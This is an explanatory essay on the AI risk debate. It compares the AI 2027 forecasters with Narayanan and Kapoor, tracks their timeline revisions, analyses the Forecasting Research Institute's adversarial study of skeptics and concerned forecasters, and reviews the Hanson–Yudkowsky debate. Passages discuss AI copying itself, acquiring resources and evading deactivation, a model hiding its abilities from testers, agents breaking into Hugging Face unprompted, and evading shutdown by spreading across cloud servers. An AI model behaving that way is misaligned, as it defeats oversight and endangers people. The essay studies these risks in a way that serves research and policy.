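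Narayanan and Kapoor warned that looking for a position between the two texts may produce an inconsistent mixture. They added that if they were wrong, they would probably be "wrong wholesale". The AI 2027 writers often asked them what the world would look like in 2027, and Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would look much like 2025. When pressed to describe 2035 or 2045, they declined, because they think people's choices could lead to radically different futures.

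Some combinations are consistent, though, as the guide acknowledges. Narayanan and Kapoor base their economic forecast on slow adoption, and their view of safety on the claim that people can control AI without first aligning it. Someone who accepts the first argument but rejects the second might expect offices to change slowly and still fear that a system inside an AI company will escape control before most offices adopt it.

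### Eleven points of agreement

In July 2025 members of both groups spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a joint article the two sides published that November, lists eleven points of agreement. Several concern "strong AGI", meaning systems that learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything people can, but faster and more cheaply. The table gives the first six points.

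| Subject | What both sides accepted | What they still disputed |
|---|---|---|
| AI before strong AGI | It will be a normal technology that spreads fairly gradually | How long that period will last |
| Strong AGI within a decade | It would not be normal at all | Whether it is likely. The AI 2027 writers thought so. Narayanan and Kapoor thought it would need slow learning from the real world |
| Benchmarks | AI will probably match or beat experts on most existing ones within a few years | How much this reveals about replacing people at work |
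| Everyday tasks | In 2029 AI may still fail at booking a flight, and strong AGI will probably not have arrived | Whether such faults will last five to ten years or much longer |
| Overall importance | AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far more important will quickly follow |
| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, and it must not be the only defence | Whether other controls would hold against superhuman AI |

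Both sides also agreed that today's AI must not control critical systems, that companies should be open about safety and accept independent audits, and that governments need more technical expertise. They thought the spread of AI through the economy was generally good. Finally, they agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one.

The second point is a smaller concession than it seems. Strong AGI, as the article defines it, would adapt to new situations as well as the best people do, so it would already be free of many of the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. They accept that their view would have failed in such a world, but they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

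### How the forecasts have moved

The AI Futures Project first moved its forecasts later and then, during 2026, moved them earlier. The milestones in the table differ. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human programmers. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI that the company would rather keep than the best human researchers in the world.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
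|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

The writers attributed the delays of 2025 to events and to improvements in their model. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised the estimate to about 75%.

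By April programming agents had improved faster than the group expected. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he also lowered the bar he thought an automated coder would need to meet, from succeeding on 80% of tasks that take a person three years to succeeding on 80% of tasks that take one year. In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

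The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. A year earlier, three of them had agreed in the joint article that strong AGI would probably not come before 2029.

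Their main reason was METR's finding that Anthropic's models had been improving nearly twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast. The group estimates that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%.

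Such a surprise is a reason to doubt the old forecast, but also to check the measurement. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update, says that METR's 95% interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and that different assumptions about how hard the tests were gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR called the 80% a guess. It also concluded that growth in computing power for training could not explain the change, but the public version of its report omits the evidence. The case for 2027 is serious if the figure is 1.9, but if it is 1.1, AI would have sped up progress by less than a tenth and the new forecast would lose its main support.

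### Automating tasks and automating research

In 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor began to treat self-improvement as a real possibility, though they did not shorten their timelines. In the 2025 guide they had written that the field was nowhere close to it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said that their framework was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as self-improvement, made AI's future effects very different from its past ones. He still thought no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

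Anthropic then published a chart of how much of its research and development it delegates to AI. Narayanan responded that people were confusing several things. A company can delegate a task without fully automating it, and it can automate every task without automating the process that connects them. Automating that process may not speed up progress, and faster progress may not amount to an intelligence explosion. He pointed to software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code. They ship updates somewhat faster but still need engineers, and he found it unclear how much their users have gained.

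METR's later report bears on one of those steps. It suggests that automation has already sped up progress at Anthropic, at least on METR's benchmarks. But most of the tests behind that result have clear goals and answers that a computer or a person can check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the gap between AI performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones is growing. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. The study is early evidence about particular agents, and Narayanan thinks developers may overcome these weaknesses soon. If they do, his side will have to rely much more on barriers outside the laboratory.

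### Resilience or a pause

The two groups now recommend very different policies. Lifland and his colleagues want an industry-wide pause, or at least a much slower pace, followed by an international agreement. They think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would put humanity in an extremely bad position.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harms that nobody can fully predict. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous AI out of most people's hands. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they call nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. For example, a government could try to prevent an engineered epidemic by stopping terrorists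 from obtaining a capable model, but that defence would be gone if one leaked. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching for outbreaks and stockpiling protective equipment would still help.

Such measures are worth having on either view, but they help most against human attackers and limited accidents. They would help less against an AI that could disable several defences at once, which is the danger AI 2027 warns about. Narayanan does support one restriction aimed at that danger. He thinks people can stay in control if they oversee AI research at enough points, and he would rather regulate closed loops, in which AI builds its successors without human involvement, than the amount of computing power a company uses.

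Kapoor and his co-authors think taking AI seriously also means removing some of the barriers that slow it down. On 10 November, the day the AI Futures Project published its update, they announced a research organisation called the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They give the example of medicine, where AI may find new drugs quickly but clinical trials take years. They want to know whether computer simulations could safely replace part of the testing. Success would speed up the diffusion that their framework predicts will be slow.

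### Two other ways to read the dispute

Williams holds a position between the two camps, responsible scepticism, which he also attributes to Narayanan. He first doubts the AI 2027 view on general grounds, because it predicts the largest and fastest transformation in history within a few years, and extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. This is a reason to start with a low probability, but not to keep it low once relevant evidence arrives, such as METR's result. Despite his doubts, Williams thinks the chance that the other side is right should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

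In Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell instead compares language models to markets and bureaucracies, which process more information than any person could. When a mine floods and the price of copper rises, manufacturers use less copper without knowing about the flood. A bureaucracy reduces complicated lives to categories that officials can act on. Farrell thinks language models do something similar with the huge body of writing and pictures people have produced.

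Farrell borrows from the statistician Cosma Shalizi the idea that a singularity, a technological upheaval that no one can predict, began with the Industrial Revolution. He calls it a "Slow Singularity" and sees AI as its latest stage. On this account, societies adapt slowly because people fight over which changes should happen and who should benefit. This explains the slow adaptation that Narayanan and Kapoor mostly describe, and it suggests that political conflict, as well as habit, will determine how fast AI spreads.

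Farrell wants social scientists to study how AI changes relations among people, and doubts that they are ready to. In his comparison, he does not estimate whether AI will automate AI research in 2027, or what such a system would do. He recognises that anyone persuaded by *AI 2027* will regard the social upheavals that interest him as "irrelevant froth", because the question for them is whether any people will be left in a couple of decades.

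## What happened when forecasters from both sides tried to find what divides them?

The Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people with opposing views to argue about AI risk for eight weeks, and recorded their probability estimates at the start and end. This was two years before the two-day workshop that led to the eleven points of agreement.

The project grew out of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar and the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about threats to humanity in a four-stage process. The organisers gave them incentives to share persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13%.

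Some readers thought the participants had not engaged enough. Alexander suspected that many of them had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months was too little time when they also had a dozen other questions to consider. Peter McCluskey, a participant, had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. The institute designed its next study partly to test these complaints.

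### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together two groups of eleven. The "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The "concerned" group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which included extinction and any collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

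Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes. Moderators led about 35 of these calls and ran an online forum. The skeptics read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

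After all this, the skeptics' median estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Rosenberg and colleagues published the full results in 2024. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) presented the study again in the December issue of *Risk Analysis*.

Even this small convergence owed little to the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously that spring, after the release of GPT-4. One of the three cut their estimate from 60% to 30%.

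Some skeptics raised their forecasts and others lowered them. One started at 0.000001%, then estimated a roughly 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change that forecast, almost certainly upwards. That skeptic realised this meant the forecast was already too low, and raised it to 0.0001%.

People who take part in such exercises often keep their views. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars surveyed said that working with an opponent had changed someone's beliefs, 24% said it had not, and about 41% gave answers too complicated to classify.

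### Did the groups understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap. The groups might not understand each other's arguments, might expect different events by 2030, might expect different things from AI over a much longer period, or might disagree about matters broader than AI, such as how fast the world usually changes.

At the end, the organisers tested mutual understanding by asking each participant for the three best arguments on each side. The lists matched well. Concerned participants knew that the skeptics doubted long chains of theoretical reasoning and thought it very hard to kill everyone. The skeptics knew that the other group saw alignment as an unsolved technical problem and expected competition to make developers careless. The skeptics also credited the concerned side with an argument its own members seldom mentioned, that an extreme danger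 deserves caution even if it is unlikely.

Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate evidence" against the first explanation in their summary and "strong evidence" in their conclusion. "Moderate" fits better, because a person can summarise an argument accurately without seeing why anyone finds it convincing, and some participants still complained that the other group had misunderstood them. The skeptics also had extra reading and sessions with specialists, while the concerned group spent less than half as long on the project. The study is therefore good evidence that superforecasters don't give low estimates merely because nobody has explained the danger to them, but weaker evidence about how well the concerned group had absorbed the skeptics' way of thinking.

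### How to measure a crux

If the groups disagreed mainly about the next few years, certain events before 2030 should bring their views together. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, and asked participants to spend about ten minutes on each of 33 of them and about an hour on each of four. For each question, participants gave the probability of a "yes" and the probability of existential catastrophe if the answer was "yes". Together with their overall estimate of catastrophe, these two numbers determine what their estimate should be if the answer is "no".

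Rosenberg and colleagues used these figures to calculate each question's value of information (VOI), which is how much a person expects the answer to change his or her estimate:

VOI = P(yes) × D(estimate after yes, estimate now) + P(no) × D(estimate after no, estimate now)

D(q, p) = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

D is the expected improvement in a forecaster's score from replacing the old estimate p with the new estimate q, if q is correct. The logarithms are to base 10. The report's example is a forecaster called Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show some dangerous ability by 2030, which would raise her estimate of the risk to 28%. Otherwise her estimate would fall to 15.7%. Her VOI is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045. Learning whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth about 0.217 to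 her, so learning whether AI shows the ability by 2030 is worth about 2% of that maximum.

Few of the real questions scored even that high for the median person in either group, and people differed about which question was best. When Rosenberg and colleagues took each person's own best question, the median value was about 5% of the maximum in the concerned group and 10% among the skeptics.

No question about the near future could be expected to move the skeptics very far. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of seeing evidence that would raise that estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Extremely alarming evidence might still change a skeptic's mind, but the skeptic has to think such evidence is unlikely to appear.

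Several popular topics turned out to be poor cruxes. The median person in each group would learn nothing about the risk from hearing that the American economy had grown by 4% a year until 2030, or that the government had made companies test AI systems before deployment. Another question was whether AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by 2030. The median skeptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%. AI has since done so. As Alexander pointed out to Pinker, an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and in November 2026 a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, both of which are Millennium problems. By the participants' own figures, this should hardly have changed their views of the danger.

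Value of discrimination (VOD) applies the same idea to two people. For estimates p and q, the measure of disagreement simplifies to

disagreement = (p − q) × (log(p / (1 − p)) − log(q / (1 − q)))

VOD is two people's disagreement now minus their expected disagreement after they learn the answer. A positive value means they should end up closer together, and a negative value means they should move apart.

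### Blake, Yael and the AI that copies itself

The best question for narrowing the gap was whether evaluators would find that AI could survive on its own. A "yes" requires METR, or a group with similar aims, to conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves without human help, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment. Rosenberg and colleagues paired every skeptic with every concerned participant. For 49 of the 121 pairs, this question would reduce disagreement more than any other that would be settled by 2030. The next-best question ranked first for only seven pairs.

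Pairs of skeptical and concerned participants were ranked by the share of their disagreement that the answer should remove, and the median pair was a skeptic called Blake and a concerned participant called Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk of existential catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15.0% | 31.5% | |
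| Estimated risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Estimated risk if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Rosenberg and colleagues needed a single probability of a "yes" to calculate the expected gap between Blake and Yael once the answer is known. They took the geometric mean of the two people's odds, which gives a probability of 22.17%. The gap is 30.3 points after a "yes" and 19.2 after a "no", so the expected gap is 0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points.

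Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48 points instead, and say that the question removes 5.35% of the disagreement. The percentage is right on their logarithmic measure, by which the disagreement is 0.493 now and would be 0.696 after a "yes" and 0.401 after a "no". The expected value is 0.466, a fall of about 5.3%. But taking 5.35% off 22.7 points gives almost exactly 21.48, so they seem to have applied a percentage from the logarithmic scale to a gap in percentage points. With the correction, the gap narrows by about 1.0 point instead of 1.2, and on either figure about 95% of the disagreement would remain.

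Yael and Blake would move closer together only if the answer were "no". If evaluators found the abilities, Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly react, so they would be further apart than before. If 2030 passed without such a finding, Yael would be somewhat reassured. In the combined forecast, a "no" is more than three times as likely as a "yes", so on average the gap between them narrows.

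This result also depends on averaging their probabilities. By her own figures, Yael expects no change in her estimate, because 0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × 19.4 is 22.9, her starting estimate. On average, the gap should stay about the same if she is right about the chance of a "yes", and fall to about 20.9 points if Blake is right. They should therefore converge only to the extent that Yael has overestimated the chance that AI will soon acquire these abilities.

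Other participants would react more strongly, and a clear "yes" from an evaluator could even reassure some of the people who worry most. Kim, a skeptic, would go from 0.02% to 5%, and called a self-copying AI virus "an incredibly scary thing". Ume, from the concerned group, would drop from 60% to 3%, because a dangerous system clever enough to pass such tests would, in Ume's view, probably be clever enough to hide its abilities. A system that displayed them openly was therefore more likely to be on our side. Zoe thought that catching the behaviour by 2030 would at least show that people were testing AI well.

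### News that would push the groups apart

The question expected to widen the gap most asked whether at least three of five well-known alignment researchers, including Christiano and Soares, would say by 2030 that their estimates of existential risk had halved. Riley, in the concerned group, put the risk at 30% and would lower that to 15% if this happened or raise it to 33.8% if it didn't. Claire, a skeptic, would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Both thought it probably wouldn't happen, so Riley would probably become more worried, and their disagreement should grow by about 10% on the logarithmic measure.

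American policy had a similar effect. The median concerned participant gave a 65% chance that by 2030 the government would be carrying out at least four of twelve AI policy proposals by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, and the median skeptic gave 15%. Everyone in the concerned group would feel safer if the government did this, so a failure to act would disappoint them, while the median skeptic's estimate of the risk would stay the same.

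The two groups also disagreed about economic growth. The organisers asked whether world output would exceed its previous peak by more than 15% in some year by 2070. The median skeptic gave this a 2% chance and the median concerned participant 43%, and every skeptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. But even within each group, participants disagreed about how such growth would affect the risk. Ten of the 22 said it would raise their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference.

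Vincent and Stella, both in the concerned group, read the growth question very differently. Vincent put the risk at 60% if the growth happened and 13.9% if it did not, reasoning that an AI that could transform the economy would have much in common with one that could end the world. Stella put it at 1% with the growth and 19.8% without. She noticed that the official rules excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so a "yes" would mean that people had learned to control very powerful systems. Some of the split may therefore come from how closely people read the rules. Economists and safety researchers often argue about whether AI will cause explosive growth, but this result suggests that resolving that question would not by itself settle how dangerous AI is.

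### Agreement about the next thousand years

The groups agreed much more about the long run. At a participant's suggestion, the organisers asked about several good and bad outcomes over the next thousand years. "Powerful AI" meant AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. "Severe harm" meant that AI, including through deliberate misuse, caused extinction, halved the world's population, or brought human well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. The table gives the medians.

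| Forecast | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 but is not widely used | 4% | 20.4% |
| AI intentionally causes extinction by 2100 | 12% | 0.02% |
| Severe harm before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Severe harm between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Severe harm between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Severe harm at some point in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
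| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The skeptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30% because each is a separate median. Even so, the concerned group clearly expected most of the danger this century, while the skeptics spread it over the whole millennium.

The skeptics expected powerful AI by 2100 but thought it would displace humans only about 350 years later. Three of them said it never would. They thought a long tail of important jobs would still need people, as with self-driving cars, and that robots would improve more slowly than software. They also saw a fair chance that society would build powerful AI and then decide not to use it widely, or find it too expensive. These reasons rest on the assumptions that ability comes in separate pieces and that institutions adapt slowly. Someone who thinks one very capable system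 could solve the remaining problems itself has no reason to expect a delay of centuries.

The similar totals of 30% and 40% are weak evidence that the two groups agree. The category is broad enough to include a government that uses AI to run a miserable surveillance state. Nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over centuries, so the similarity may only reflect both groups' reluctance to sound confident about the year 3000. The groups also disagree about more than whether a few people would survive in remote places, because the gap stayed wide when the organisers asked about sudden mass death this century. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median skeptic gave 1%.

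### Whose change of mind counts?

The fourth explanation was that the groups had different general worldviews. The skeptics tended to start by assuming that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group tended to start from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The two groups also disagreed about which claims are extraordinary enough to need extraordinary evidence.

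The best numerical evidence concerns whom each side trusts. For the skeptics, the most informative question was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would, by 2030, put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. It gave the skeptics 1.15% of the maximum possible information and the concerned group 0.43%. For the concerned group, the most informative question that would be settled by 2030 was whether the alignment researchers would halve their estimates. It gave the concerned group 2.43% of the maximum possible information and the median skeptic none. Gus, a skeptic, wrote that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me", and that their reasons for changing their minds would matter more than the change itself.

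Rosenberg and colleagues suggest two ways to explain this. People may follow their friends and colleagues in order to fit in. Or, when someone whose judgement they trust changes their mind, they may take it as a sign that important evidence has appeared. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second is more likely, but their data can't separate the two. An experiment could help by giving participants the same new argument under different authors' names. If a skeptic found it persuasive only when it seemed to come from a superforecaster, the author's standing would be part of the reason.

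The participants' notes show some social influence. One skeptic doubled an estimate because most people's were higher, and explained the change as "Wisdom of the crowds". Another raised an estimate partly after learning that a particular person was more worried than expected. Such changes can be reasonable, since other people may know something useful, but they mean that the 22 forecasts are not fully independent. The effect could be much stronger among people who have worked together for years.

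Another rival explanation is how the participants were chosen. In the tournament, the median expert's estimate of extinction risk was about eight times the median superforecaster's. In the 2023 study, the concerned group's final estimate was about 170 times the skeptics'. The questions differed slightly, but the gap grew mainly because the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of the concerned participants. Others came from the wider effective altruism community, whose members try to do the most good they can and often worry about AI. The 170-fold gap therefore doesn't measure how far AI experts in general differ from superforecasters.

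People also select themselves before anyone recruits them, as Field's respondents may have done when they chose their professions. Superforecasters earned their title by doing well on questions about the next year or two, where forecasts of little change are often right. Such questions may favour people who already expect little change, or train others to expect it. If so, background assumptions could help produce the estimates, or people could pick up both from their profession. This study can't distinguish these possibilities either.

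### Small groups and quick forecasts

With eleven people in each group, one unusual participant can change a ranking. Rosenberg and colleagues tested for this by repeatedly drawing new groups of eleven from the same participants, allowing repeats. The concerned group's top questions ranked consistently high. Most of the order among the skeptics' questions was noise, although the question about superforecasters changing their minds outranked each of the others in about three quarters of the draws.

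People also find it hard to predict how they would react to an event that has not happened. One question was about "warning shots", two AI disasters within three years of each other, the second larger than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that these would raise the risk to 37%. After about an hour's thought on a slightly different version, the median was 17%, below the group's usual estimate. Concerned participants also often said that new AI policies would barely affect their forecasts, but several lowered their forecasts when politicians began to pay attention. People's estimates also drifted during the study. The Forecasting Research Institute's public data package, *adversarial-collab*, warns that the same person's overall estimate may differ from one crux to the next.

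The study also doesn't prove that no better crux exists. It covered only questions that the participants and organisers had thought of or borrowed, and it didn't test how people would react if several surprising events happened together. Evidence that AI could copy itself, deceive its testers and rewrite its own software might move a skeptic much more than any one of those findings alone. In a related paper, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for better questions by interviewing 21 AI experts and three superforecasters. They found 75 questions whose answers participants expected to change their views significantly, so there are still many possible cruxes to examine.

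### What the 2026 panel adds

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a much larger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Its June 2026 results make it hard to argue that superforecasters are calm because they expect slow progress. In 2022, the median superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, five years later than the median expert did. By 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks two years sooner than the median expert did, and expected AGI three years sooner. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists.

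The two groups have also moved closer on how important AI will be. The panel uses Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average forecast for AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06, cutting the difference by about half. These averages come from 264 people who answered both times, so the change is not due to new members joining the panel.

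Yet the superforecasters were more likely than the experts to expect a good overall effect on the United States. This fits the 2023 finding that most questions about AI's abilities were poor cruxes. Someone can expect AI to improve very quickly and still think that people will control it, or that catastrophe is hard to bring about. The comparison with 2023 is indirect, however, because the panel's experts are a broader group than the safety researchers who argued with Blake and Kim.

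The question about AI copying itself stays open until the end of 2030. In 2026 AI agents showed some of the relevant skills, most clearly when they broke into Hugging Face without human direction. But a break-in doesn't show that a model can copy itself, obtain what it needs to keep running and survive attempts to switch it off. People could disagree about that last condition even after a successful test. An AI might pass by renting servers from several cloud companies and starting a new copy whenever someone shuts one down, but hiding inside a secured computing centre would be much harder. In 2023 James, a skeptic, thought the abilities might be so weak when they appeared that the answer would be "Yes, but only barely", and that people would probably respond by strengthening their defences.

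## Do the two sides disagree about facts, values or what counts as evidence?

The two groups in the 2023 study could repeat each other's arguments but disagreed about which kinds of argument deserve weight. Hanson and Yudkowsky had come to the same disagreement within about a week of starting their main debate in 2008, and they spent several posts arguing over how to reason about something that has never happened.

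### Tested concepts or causal reasoning

Hanson wanted to rely on concepts that had already proved useful elsewhere. In "Abstraction, Not Analogy" he explained that an abstraction keeps some details and drops the rest, and that the right one depends on the question. To work out how hard a hammer hits, for example, you need its length and the weight of its head but can ignore its colour, which matters if you want to hang the hammer on the wall as decoration. For the future of AI, Hanson chose the concepts economists use to study innovation and growth, because thousands of researchers had spent decades testing them.

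His best argument was that new theories are too easy to invent. A clever person can usually find some concept that makes a distant event look likely, and nobody can check it until the event arrives. In "Test Near, Apply Far" he imagined a physicist who explains the voids in the distant universe by a new kind of matter. The physicist should find or make some of this matter nearby before anyone believes the explanation. In "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans" he imagined a firm that tries many models of demand for its product. In almost all of them, demand grows either very slowly or explosively, so the firm tells investors that even a small chance of the explosive case justifies the risk. The firm's arithmetic may be right, but very few million-dollar investments have earned billions.

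Yudkowsky agreed that past cases are often the best guide. People planning an ordinary project tend to be too optimistic, and they do better to ask how long similar projects took. But in "The Weak Inside View" he argued that relying on past cases fails when something is new and the causes behind the old pattern have changed. He thought the best anyone can do then is reason from causes to rough conclusions.

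His example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He argued that because human engineers produced that trend, engineers who thought a million times faster should speed it up, though he could not say by how much. This is a strong argument, because someone who merely extended the old curve would have to predict no change.

Yudkowsky also thought Hanson's tested concepts relied on a hidden, untested choice about what to group together. He wrote in "Whence Your Abstractions?" that to put human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI in one category "is very nearly to finish your thesis right there". Several theories can also fit the same history. Progress in chips, for example, might depend on time, investment or how fast researchers think. These explanations are hard to tell apart while humans do the research, but they lead to very different forecasts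 once machines do it.

A forecaster using Hanson's method could miss an event with no real precedent. When Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have foreseen human intelligence using only concepts tested before it existed, Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough to go on. Yudkowsky's method is to reason from causes, and a person who does this may leave out the most important one and so give a convincing account of an event that never happens.

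Hanson's rule is also hard to apply consistently. He offered his own model of an economy with machine workers as an example of the right approach. Yudkowsky objected that it left out minds faster than human ones, and asked how many new assumptions a model could contain before it counted as untested. Hanson answered that simple economic models combine the number of workers, their hours and their speed into one quantity of labour. Yudkowsky replied that nine women cannot have a baby in one month, and that having a hundred times as many researchers is not the same as having researchers who think a hundred times as fast. Hanson accepted that a model could treat speed separately.

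### Which claim is extraordinary?

The 2023 forecasters split in much the same way. Blake, a skeptic, said that when theory meets reality, "reality usually overwhelms theory". Wesley, from the concerned group, thought past cases were less useful here than in most forecasting, and argued from the properties of AI instead.

Rosenberg and colleagues report that both groups accepted the rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The skeptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was that humans would go on surviving alongside something smarter than they are. Each group therefore thought the other had the burden of proof.

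Their answers to one question were especially far apart. The organisers asked what would follow if, by 2030, someone found a theoretical solution to the alignment problem that most people who had thought carefully about it agreed should work. The median member of each group gave this a 5% chance. If it happened, the median concerned participant's estimate of existential catastrophe would fall from 25% to 2%, while the median skeptic's would not change. But experts chosen by the concerned group would judge whether the solution counted, so the skeptics may have distrusted the judges as well as the theory.

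The choice of reference class, the set of past cases with which a forecaster compares a new one, can produce a similar gap before anyone looks at evidence about AI. Suppose one forecaster treats AI as a new technology. She counts 100 major technologies since 1800, none of which wiped out humanity. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate a probability from such a record. If something has happened s times in n cases, the chance that it happens next time is

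(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With s = 0 and n = 100, this gives 1/102, or about 1%. If she also counted smaller inventions and n rose to 1,000, she would get about 0.1%.

Another forecaster treats AI as the arrival of a more intelligent species. Humans are the only clear example, but they reached different continents at different times. Africa, where large mammals had evolved alongside humans, lost about a fifth of its large-mammal genera, while South America lost more than four fifths. Changes in climate probably contributed, and the share of genera lost is not quite the same as the chance that one particular species dies out. Still, this forecaster might reasonably start at 50%.

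A third forecaster, unsure which comparison fits, could take a weighted average of the two estimates. If he gives the species comparison a weight of one in twenty, he starts at 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 50%, or about 3.5%. If he gives the two equal weight, he starts at about 25%. In both cases, most of the risk comes from the species comparison, and counting more technologies would hardly change that.

Neither comparison fits AI well. No earlier technology could make its own plans, and mammoths did not design the humans who hunted them or test them first, as developers can with AI. Wesley concluded that conflicting reference classes should "cast doubt on extremely confident starting points". That applies equally to a skeptic who starts with a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster and a pessimist who starts out almost certain of it.

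### Can anyone put a number on the risk?

Some critics, including Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think these starting points are too arbitrary to use. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and an astronomer can use the laws of physics to calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. There are no past cases of extinction caused by AI, and whether it happens depends on how people and governments behave, which no physical law predicts. Any estimate therefore rests on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor object that putting a number on it makes speculation look like measurement. They accept that firm evidence of an existential danger might come too late, but argue that governments have to set priorities and already give little attention to possibilities such as alien invasion.

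Data on present harms would not help much. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, compares AI with terrorism, which has caused enough deaths for analysts to fit a trend. AI has caused far fewer. A similar calculation for AI would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe current systems, not the future ones that people fear.

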